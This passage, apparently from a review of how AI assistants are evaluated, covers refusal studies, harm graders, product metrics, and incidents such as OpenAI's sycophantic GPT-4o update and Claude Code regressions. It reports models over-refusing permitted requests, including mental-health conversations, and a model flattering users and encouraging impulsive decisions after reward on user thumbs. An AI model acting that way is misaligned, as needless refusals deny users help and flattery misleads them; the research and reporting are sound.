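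Yuan and colleagues also had a model grade how serious the failures were. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the main set of prompts, severity also shifted downwards when the researchers counted all answers, including safe ones. Counting all answers matters because a model can have a lower share of serious failures just by making more minor ones.

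### What the human reviewers found

Both the training and these results depend on graders built around OpenAI's own policies, so the human review is an important check. OpenAI recruited people with a good record on office-type tasks and gave them 2,000 of the prompts, all on topics related to illegal behaviour. Three to five people reviewed each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They rated the safety of each answer, then chose which was more helpful and which better balanced helpfulness with avoiding harm. They did not see OpenAI's policy, so they used their own idea of safety.

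| Measure | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The reviewers agreed with the automated graders that the safe-completion models were more helpful and at least as safe. They also preferred how those models balanced helpfulness and safety. Answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

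The automated and human results differ on one point. In the controlled pair, the automated grader rated the model with safe-completion training slightly less safe than the other on malicious prompts about illegal behaviour. The reviewers' scores show a small gain in safety, but they combine malicious prompts with harmless and dual-use ones, so an improvement on dual-use prompts could hide a decline on malicious ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that the extra failures were probably less serious.

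The reviewers were also judging answers to other people's requests, and they had instructions to consider possible harm when answering the balance question. A user who wanted the withheld details might have judged the same answer much more harshly. The review is good evidence that outsiders approve of these answers, but it can't show that the users were satisfied.

### Refusals in users' votes and judges' verdicts

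In Chatbot Arena, the people who write the requests vote on the answers. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) used 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single request and two answers, and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled answers identified the refusals with about 88% accuracy. It separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current news.

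Ethical refusals won 8% of comparisons when users judged, 31% when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama judged. The gap was smaller for technical refusals. These win rates overstate the disagreement because users called far more ties than the judges did. The last column below corrects for this by counting a tie as half a win, as Arena does.

| Refusal | Judged by | Won | Tied | Lost | Wins plus half of ties |
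|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Users | 8% | 41% | 51% | 28.5% |
| Ethical | GPT-4o | 31% | 19% | 50% | 40.5% |
| Ethical | Llama 3 70B | 27% | 15% | 58% | 34.5% |
| Technical | Users | 16% | 39% | 46% | 35.5% |
| Technical | GPT-4o | 27% | 14% | 59% | 34% |
| Technical | Llama 3 70B | 24% | 9% | 66% | 28.5% |

On this measure, the judges still rated ethical refusals more favorably than users did, by 12 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama, but they rated technical refusals slightly less favorably. A general bias toward short or cautious answers can't explain this result, because it would have helped both kinds of refusal.

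Many of the ties probably came from pairs in which both models refused. After Pasch adjusted for this and for length, an ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

Pasch attributes the judges' leniency to their safety training, which taught them to treat such refusals as good behaviour. That is plausible, but their ratings may also reflect possible harm to others, which a user has less reason to consider. Pasch doesn't try to settle whether the judges or the users were right.

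Both judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, especially when given a rubric. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations, using three judges that scored answers against a rubric. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of the conversations, often about psychiatric medication or patient care, Claude Fable 5 refused 3, and no other model refused any. The refusals were blank, and the judges gave them no credit for caution, scoring them near or below zero. This doesn't show how the judges would have scored a polite refusal with an ethical explanation. The paper also doesn't compare the judges' scores with users' votes, so it can't be used to update Pasch's estimate.

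### Which refusals people tolerate

How a model refuses also affects how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 Americans to talk with chatbots and rate 3,840 answers. Each participant received a request and a motive to imagine, such as asking for classic jokes to compile a light-hearted book or to offend people. The chatbot refused flatly, refused with reasons, offered something related, answered fully, or gave "partial compliance", which is general information without specifics.

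People liked full answers best. Partial compliance was next best, lowering ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again by less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The motive people imagined having had very little effect on the ratings overall, and they preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions.

This supports OpenAI's move towards limited answers, but a safe-completion answer may openly decline part of the request, whereas partial compliance in the study was deliberately vague and never told people that the model was withholding anything. Some participants may have preferred it because they didn't realise that the model had refused. The study also used single, prewritten answers and mostly innocent-looking requests, and the researchers couldn't confirm that people stayed in role.

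The reward models that Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested often ranked partial compliance lowest, and several ranked flat refusals highest when the user's motive was malicious. Training on those scores would push a model away from partial compliance, the style of refusal that people disliked least.

Newer models still rarely give partial answers to harmful requests, although many offer other help. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. The models answered in full 17% of the time, answered in part 4% and refused 77%. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, the kind that Arena's users liked least, and 39% provided a safe alternative. Some models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, but newer OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never did. The researchers didn't test how users felt about these responses.

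Developers can also raise a model's score for refusal quality without knowing whether users benefit. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt telling a model to refuse warmly, suggest a coping step and refer the person to professional help. The overall score given by a model judge rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. But the prompt had explicitly requested two of the judge's four criteria, psychological grounding and referral to outside help. The judge's agreement with two human raters was moderate (kappas of 0.57 and 0.61), and neither rater was a person in distress.

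Most of these studies cover one refusal at a time. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) points out that people may see an occasional refusal as caution but repeated refusals as incompetence, and that researchers have paid little attention to how often a model refuses.

### Whether users leave after a refusal

Conversation logs can show what users do after a real refusal, but simply comparing users who were refused with those who weren't is misleading, because risky requests are refused more often and the people who make them may be more likely to leave anyway. An A/B test would avoid this problem, but the company running it would have to deliberately answer risky requests.

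*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses the randomness in models' answers instead. Most chat services choose each word partly at random, so a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. If chance decides which users are refused, any difference between what they do next and what the other users do next is an effect of the refusal.

The method starts with messages that a moderation tool rates as at least slightly risky. A model judge labels the first answer as a refusal or not, and the log shows whether the user sent another message. The goal is to estimate

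$$\tau = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = 1\,]$$

where *T* = 1 means that the model refused, *Y*(1) is whether the user continues after a refusal, and *Y*(0) is whether the same user would have continued after an answer. Nobody can observe *Y*(0) for a user who got a refusal, so the method estimates it from conversations with similar wording and risk scores that the model answered. One version directly matches near-duplicate messages. The main version uses all the conversations and adjusts for how likely each was to get a refusal.

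Kireyev applied this to 15 models in two public collections of conversations. Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, so there were 19 estimates, 13 of which were precise enough to report as main results. In seven of those 13, the share of users who continued was 3 to 17 percentage points lower after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect, for different reasons. GPT-4.1 mini's estimate was very close to zero, with a margin of error under one point. GPT-3.5-turbo's was much less certain, with a range from a 6-point loss to a 22-point gain.

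The adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users refused by Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation than its other users. After the adjustment, the gap was only 3 points, which could be due to chance. The effect of a refusal also varied with the users. After a refusal by the same version of GPT-4o, users were 7.6 points less likely to continue in general traffic and 2.9 points less likely in conversations selected for risk.

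The method assumes that the wording and risk score capture everything that influences both the refusal and the user's decision to continue. This assumption would fail if, for example, the model recognised attempts to trick it that the adjustment missed, and the people making them were unusually persistent. A hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn six of the 13 estimates, but a weaker one could overturn the others. The method also requires the model to sometimes answer the kinds of request it refuses, so very cautious models can be the hardest to study. Llama-2-13b-chat, for example, refused 68% of risky requests, leaving too few similar answered ones for a precise estimate.

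Users who send another message after a refusal aren't necessarily satisfied. In the GPT-3.5-turbo conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the request. The data also come from older models on sites popular with enthusiasts, and they show only whether people sent another message, not whether they stopped using the product. They are good evidence that refusals make some users leave a conversation, but they can't be used to estimate how many customers a current product would lose.

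### When users' dislike should count

Refusing a harmless request protects nobody and leaves the user without an answer. The user's annoyance is then good evidence that the refusal was a mistake. A refusal may also fail to prevent harm when the danger is real. Hashemzadeh and colleagues argue that blunt refusals can push people in distress towards services with fewer safeguards. A developer who dismisses users' complaints as an unavoidable side effect of safety could therefore miss both kinds of failure.

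But the user is often not the person at risk. Someone who obtains a stranger's home address gets what they wanted, while the stranger is put in danger. The participants who preferred full answers while playing people with bad motives show why user satisfaction can't be the only standard. Votes for flattering answers likewise don't show that flattery is good for people. If a model starts refusing stalkers, their satisfaction should fall. Kireyev warns against using his method to maximise engagement and says operators should weigh lost users against the harm that refusals prevent.

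A policy grader measures whether an answer follows a policy. None of these evaluations observed harm to anyone, so neither a higher grade nor users' dislike is enough to show whether a model became safer.

The best approach is to evaluate different kinds of request separately. Users' judgments should count the most on harmless requests. On clearly malicious ones, they should have little influence on whether the model refuses, though they can still help a developer make refusals less insulting. For dual-use requests, evaluators also need to estimate how much the withheld details would help someone cause harm. Yuan and colleagues divided their automated results this way, but they used a model to assign the categories and acknowledge that it tended to label some dual-use requests as malicious.

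### Are harm graders stricter than people?

Automated graders can usually recognise a refusal. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), two model judges agreed closely with an expert on 1,540 answers (kappas above 0.89). Graders can err in either direction. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three graders matched the human majority on 45 of 50 answers and mistook the other five for refusals. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a detector counted some replies as engaging with a dangerous request when they had directed the person to support services. Such errors may become more common as models give limited answers in place of flat refusals.

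Judging harm is harder, and several graders have been stricter than people. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech and other audio, had people label 500 answers. The automated judge marked as unsafe 43 of the 314 answers that people considered safe, but missed only 3 of the 186 that people considered unsafe. As a result, it rated 45% of the sample unsafe, compared with 37% for people. It often reacted to a sensitive topic even when the answer was harmless. Hashemzadeh and colleagues also found GPT-4o stricter than human raters in a check of 152 answers.

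In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge disagreed with mental-health experts in a similar way. It caught 92% to 95% of the replies that the experts considered harmful, so it seems to have erred mostly by calling acceptable replies harmful. It agreed with the experts 78% to 87% of the time, but its kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.33 to 0.39.

Other graders are too lenient. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 93% of 200 answers, but 13 of the 14 disagreements were harmful answers that it had labeled safe. The paper concludes that its reported rates of harm are slightly too low. They may be much too low, because the sample contained 100 answers that the judge had labeled safe and 100 that it had labeled unsafe, and people considered 13 of the "safe" answers harmful. If the judge flagged 10% of all answers and made errors at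 the same rates as in the sample, the true share of harmful answers would be about 22% (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13).

Strictness depends partly on the judge. *StereoTales* (2026) compared 23 models' ratings of harmful stereotypes with human ratings. Google's Gemini and Gemma models rated the stereotypes as less harmful than people did, while several OpenAI models' ratings were close to people's or slightly stricter. The subject also matters. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges more reliable on obvious harms such as violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance.

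Automated judges seem to agree with people more when they are given specific criteria. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge checked each answer for one violation. Its agreement with people (kappa 0.71) was almost as high as people's agreement with each other (0.76). Zeng and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.86 by writing separate instructions for each category of risk. They cite a kappa of 0.69 for an earlier benchmark that used one set of instructions throughout, though the two benchmarks also had different questions.

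A strict grader can teach a model to refuse too much, depending on how the reward is calculated. The judge in *SARSteer* wrongly flagged about 14% of safe answers. If a developer used that judge and rewarded only safety, a safe, informative answer would get 0.86 on average and a flat refusal 1.0, so refusing would get the higher reward. With OpenAI's formula and the invented scores above, the informative answer would get about 0.52 (0.6 × 0.86) and the flat refusal 0.10. Multiplying by helpfulness therefore protects against occasional false alarms, but if the grader flagged nearly every answer on a topic, refusing would still get the higher reward.

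## Evidence from deployed products

A company with a live product can log what its users do instead of recruiting people to judge answers. Kireyev's study of refusals used logs of whether the user sent another message. Product teams also track thumbs up and down, return visits, session length and complaints. These signals come from people doing their own tasks, but each can be misleading about what users think.

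### What product signals record

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows how someone felt about one answer, usually before they acted on it. Many people never press either button, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 90% of 1,000 users are happy with an answer. If 1% of the happy users and 10% of the unhappy ones press a button, the company gets nine thumbs up and ten thumbs down.

Users may also approve of answers that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for three risks: distorting the user's beliefs, making moral judgments for them and taking over personal decisions. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more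 often than average. Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, which a thumbs-up given before sending would not reflect. The classifiers measured the potential for harm, however, so the study doesn't show that most of these users were worse off.

Return visits can reflect habit, and some people come back only because the assistant's first answer didn't work. Session length is also hard to interpret, because people may leave after one message if the answer is right but stay much longer if they have to correct the assistant's mistakes. A very long session can also be a sign of dependence. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude over 40 to 300 or more exchanges, on matters as basic as whether to shower or eat first.

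Complaints can reveal problems that a company's tests don't cover, but a small group can write most of them, and some users leave without complaining. Companies also struggle to tell whether a few early complaints indicate a real problem. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that the company couldn't easily distinguish the first reports of worse answers in August 2025 from the usual variation in feedback. Three infrastructure bugs had caused the worse answers.

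### Can an automated score predict an A/B test?

Any of these signals is more informative in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product. If return visits rise after an ordinary release, the cause might be the start of a school term or the arrival of a new group of customers. In an A/B test, both groups experience the same outside events and contain a similar mix of people, so a clear difference in their behaviour is an effect of the version they used.

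A/B tests are slow, though. At Meta, each one takes seven days, and teams have more versions to test than slots. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automated score could predict the results. The study covered 489 comparisons between a candidate version and the version it might replace, drawn from 27 A/B experiments on a Meta assistant. Some candidates were different snapshots of a model in training, and others had different standing instructions, or system prompts.

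Li and colleagues describe the prediction as a chain of three links.

Meta trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours of the end of their last one, but its A/B experiments measured the change in engagement over seven days. If quick returns don't correlate with higher engagement over the week, even a perfectly accurate classifier won't predict the results of those experiments.

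The classifier was trained on logged conversations with earlier versions of the assistant, but it has to score answers from new versions. Even if it is accurate on the old logs, it could wrongly score a kind of answer that only a new version gives.

Each version answered the same 4,832 prompts taken from real conversations, and the classifier scored the answers. The prompts have to bring out the differences that will affect users in the experiment. The last step, calibration, converts the difference in average scores into a predicted change in engagement. Meta's formula is a weighted sum of four quantities known before the experiment, including the difference in classifier scores and a coarse label for whether the candidate is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

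An error in an early step carries through to the end, because calibration cannot correct for a label that measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues tested the whole process against the experiments but did not validate the first two steps separately.

### What the 81.1% means

For each comparison, the predictor either forecasts a rise or fall in engagement or makes no call because its margin of error includes zero. A call is correct if the experiment found a clear effect in the same direction. Precision is the share of calls that are correct. Recall is the share of the experiments' clear effects that the predictor called correctly. F1 combines the two:

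$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct calls}}{\text{calls made} + \text{clear effects in the experiments}}$$

A predictor that flags every case has low precision, and one that flags only the easiest cases has low recall, so neither scores well on F1.

For the main test, the researchers applied the formula unchanged to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, 68 of which showed a clear effect. The calibrated predictor made 75 predictions, of which 58 were correct, so its F1 was 2 × 58 / (75 + 68), or 81.1%. The raw classifier score had an F1 of 34.3%, and 31 of its 72 predictions were in the wrong direction. The results depended heavily on whether the two versions being compared were in the same capability tier.

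| Comparisons | Clear effects | Raw score: correct | Raw score: wrong direction | Raw score: F1 | Calibrated: correct | Calibrated: wrong direction | Calibrated: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different tiers (35) | 35 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
| Same tier (78) | 33 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |
| All (113) | 68 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |

All the predictions in the wrong direction came from comparisons between tiers. In an earlier batch with 22 such comparisons, the classifier always predicted higher engagement, but engagement fell in all 22. The tier label alone was enough to correct the direction of these predictions. Much of the improvement from 34.3% to 81.1% therefore came from something the team knew about the models before scoring any answers.

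Within a tier, calibration raised F1 by only 3.7 points, with a plausible range from no gain to 11 points. This result matters more to Meta because it uses the predictor mainly to choose between training snapshots and between system prompts, which are usually in the same tier. On the 78 same-tier comparisons, the experiments showed no clear effect for 17 of the predictor's 42 calls. The predictor did worse on the earlier batch, where only one of 68 same-tier comparisons showed a clear effect and none of its 12 calls was correct.

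The 113 comparisons are not all independent, because comparisons within an experiment can share a control group. If the eight experiments are weighted equally, the calibrated predictor has an F1 of 63.0% and the raw score has an F1 of 16.0%. The researchers computed every prediction before its experiment began, but chose to split the results by tier after seeing the outcomes.

The choice of test conversations also affected the results. In an exploratory study, a model judge looked for the points in conversations where the next answer would matter most to the user's progress. F1 was 66.3% with 100 prompts chosen this way and 32.4% with 100 random ones. With 1,000 prompts, the advantage shrank to about 3 points. A team that can test only a small number of prompts could therefore benefit from choosing them carefully, though this study reused the data on which the researchers had tuned their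 methods.

### How Meta's other evaluators did

Li and colleagues also compared the predictor with five other automated evaluators in use at Meta, which included model judges and rule-based checks. The calibrated predictor had an F1 of 72.4% on 157 comparisons from seven experiments. The other five scored 46.7%, 45.8%, 43.9%, 16.7% and 0%. The top two figures are approximate because the researchers had to read some of the data from screenshots.

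The reported recall rates imply that about 122 of the 157 comparisons had a clear effect. Predicting the direction of all 157 by coin toss would therefore give an F1 of about 44%. Three of the five evaluators predicted engagement about as well as a coin toss, and the other two did worse.

This result shows that a team can't assume a better score from its usual evaluator will increase engagement. The five evaluators may still be good at judging answers, because an evaluator that correctly rates accurate answers higher would get a low F1 if accuracy had little effect on how often people used the assistant that week.

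The audit tested predictions of engagement, not satisfaction. A user may well return within six hours because the assistant left a bug in their code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the label can't separate users who return because the assistant helped from those who return because it didn't. They warn that tuning a product for engagement can reward needlessly long interactions, and they recommend using the predictor only to decide which versions to test first. The audit is good evidence that a company can predict some of its A/B results, but it included no survey of whether users liked the assistant.

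### The GPT-4o update that did well in A/B tests

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows why the difference between engagement and quality matters. The company finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the release.

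OpenAI's offline tests of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honest advice. OpenAI decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision.

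The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that one version, known internally as "HH", won the A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

Users may well have liked the update and used it more, as the A/B tests indicated, but the tests couldn't show whether people came back for good advice or for praise.

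The tests were also a weak check because the update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs up and down. The update was therefore likely to get more thumbs up in the A/B test whether or not its answers had improved.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. To measure how much the thumbs data contributed, the company would have to train otherwise identical versions with and without it.

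After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even if the A/B results looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its general release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the incident, says a single default personality couldn't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

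### What users missed when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. According to ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5*, the company said the new model was faster at coding, better at reasoning and writing, and less prone to factual errors. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release* notes that GPT-5 topped several charts. That September, GPT-5 Chat also led Scale AI's anonymous comparisons, which are based on people's votes.

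Many users nevertheless demanded GPT-4o back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. In about 27% of the posts, users expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and in 13% they said they depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users found GPT-5 less creative or disliked its manner, and one wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

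Lai also found that users objected to losing the choice of model. Willison pointed out at the time that OpenAI had given them no notice period. Comparing two answers can't measure this grievance, because users would have had it even if GPT-5's answers had been better in every way.

The posts can't show how many users felt this way, because they came from only 381 accounts and people who posted under a protest hashtag were bound to be unhappier than most users. Reactions also differed by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), 78.4% of Japanese posts about the change described an attachment to the model, compared with 38.2% of English ones.

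*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) used a broader source, a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in general. After GPT-5's release, 27.2% of posts expressed frustration with a version of the product, objected to the loss of GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. About three in ten of these posts also involved therapy, companionship or another emotional use. Attachment was a substantial part of the reaction, but most complaints didn't mention it.

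In the same week, ChatGPT's new automatic router, which chose the model that answered each request, was malfunctioning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem less intelligent, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025). *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* also mentions usage limits and misleading performance charts among the week's other problems. A user who got a poor answer that week may have been reacting to the router rather than to the model that OpenAI had tested.

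OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT. It said it had brought the model back because some paying users needed time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth and conversational style. It had tried to improve these qualities in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure suggests that most people didn't need GPT-4o, but it understates how many might have preferred it. Storyboard18 reported in August 2025 that free users had no access to older models and that paying users had to switch from the default model to use GPT-4o. Among hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is also several hundred thousand people.

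It is also unclear whether the newer models were measurably colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes the claim that GPT-4o's successors had lost empathy. If that is right, users may have been responding to a difference in style that the assessment didn't count as empathy, or to the loss of a model they knew.

### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

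In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software with its AI models, complained that it had become worse. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in mid-April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced them to three changes in the product. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems.

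The first change, on 4 March, reduced how long the models reasoned by default. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company judged the shorter waits worth the loss of quality. Users said the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had detected the loss, but the company had misjudged how much it would matter to users. Most people had kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but this was not good evidence that they preferred it.

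The second was a bug introduced on 26 March. Anthropic had meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour away, but the software kept deleting it on every later turn. As a result, Claude forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself. The bug got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. A benchmark made of short, uninterrupted tasks would not have revealed it either.

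The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to the models to keep most final answers under 100 words and the text between actions under 25. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. When the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both models tested, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

In this case, users noticed real faults before the company's tests detected them. Almost the reverse happened with the GPT-4o update, where early feedback was favourable and a few expert testers noticed the problem. Users are well placed to notice when a tool becomes forgetful, because it interrupts their work, but they are less likely to object to an assistant that agrees with them too much.

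### What single incidents cannot prove

These incidents show that good test results don't guarantee satisfied users, but not how often test results and users' opinions differ. Companies rarely publish detailed accounts of updates that went smoothly, and they have little reason to write about complaints that turned out to have no technical cause. A collection of published failures will therefore make automated tests look worse than they are, and may make users' complaints look more reliable than they are.

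It is also rarely clear which change users were reacting to in an incident. GPT-5's launch changed the model, the router, the usage limits and the choice of models at once. A company could separate the effects of these changes by randomly assigning users to different combinations, such as the new model with or without access to the old one. Surveying the same users several weeks later would show whether the changes affected their satisfaction as well as their engagement.

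Even with a randomised test, a company that looks only at the average can miss a strong reaction in a small group of users. Suppose a new model raises satisfaction by 0.1 points on a five-point scale for 98% of users and lowers it by 3 points for the other 2%. The average still rises by about 0.04 points. In a service with 500 million users, 10 million people would be much less satisfied.

The test also has to include the change that users will experience. If OpenAI had randomly given some people GPT-5 while leaving GPT-4o in the menu, it could have learned which model they used more, but not how they would react to losing GPT-4o.

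## Studies of people doing tasks with a model

Product logs show whether people came back, but rarely whether they got the right answer. Researchers can check this by giving people a task with a known answer and a model to help. Such experiments can separately measure how well the model does alone, how well people do with it, and what they think of it.

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) introduced HALIE, a framework for evaluating how people do tasks with a model, and applied it to social dialogue, question answering, crosswords, summarising and writing metaphors. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023), a survey, lists what HALIE added to ordinary evaluation: records of the process (such as users' edits), judgments from the people using the model, and preferences such as enjoyment.

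### Medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever sources they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected the data from August to October 2024.

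When given the full scenario directly, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using the models did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The gap between the models and the people using them was much wider for naming at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
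| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model, so if a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group did.

The scoring method may explain part of the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants with a model listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that lists more conditions has more chances of a match. But this can't explain the gap in choosing a course of action, because only one choice was right.

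The conversations failed partly because participants often left out symptoms the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant added more later in only seven of those. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

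Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one in their answers at most half as often. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

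Two cheaper tests didn't predict these failures. The models usually reached the pass mark on questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. The two groups' success at choosing a course of action was weakly related across scenarios. GPT-4o's human users did about 10 percentage points better on scenarios where simulated patients did 30 points better. Ten scenarios per model are too few to estimate this relationship precisely, but the simulated patients were clearly too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations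 of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

Adam Mahdi, the senior author, called the gap between benchmarks and real-world performance "a wake-up call" in a statement from the University of Oxford (2026). All three models are now more than two years old. Newer ones would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help users. Models that already name a relevant condition 95% of the time can improve only slightly on that measure, so users would probably benefit more from a model that asks about missing symptoms and makes clear which suggestion is most likely. The participants were acting out symptoms they had read about, and people who are ill may describe theirs differently.

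### Benchmark questions asked by people

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison with 396 questions from the MMLU benchmark, covering maths, physics and moral reasoning. HALIE had used only 30. In the main experiment, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others by chatting with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, both released in 2024. The workers earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

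When the researchers gave the models the full questions directly, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's. When people answered with a model's help, the gap was 9 points if they could consult the model immediately and 5 points if they first tried the question themselves.

The gap is bound to narrow somewhat because people also use their own knowledge. Suppose 40% of users already know the answer and ignore the model, while the rest copy it. The gap would shrink from 25 points to 15 even if every conversation went perfectly.

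Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user sending the question nearly unchanged, getting an answer and submitting it. Chang and colleagues also examined more than 300 conversations in which the user submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Users had often asked a related question that left out essential information.

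People could also improve on a model's answers, especially the weaker model's. Llama with a user was more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of the questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. Both models were useful overall. When people tried a question alone and then with a model, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and got only 10% of their right answers wrong the second time.

The researchers also trained a simulated user on real conversations. The correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy on new questions then rose from 0.41 to 0.63 with GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 with Llama. For Llama, however, the model's accuracy when asked the questions directly predicted users' accuracy almost as well (0.61).

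### Programmers' speed and their preferences

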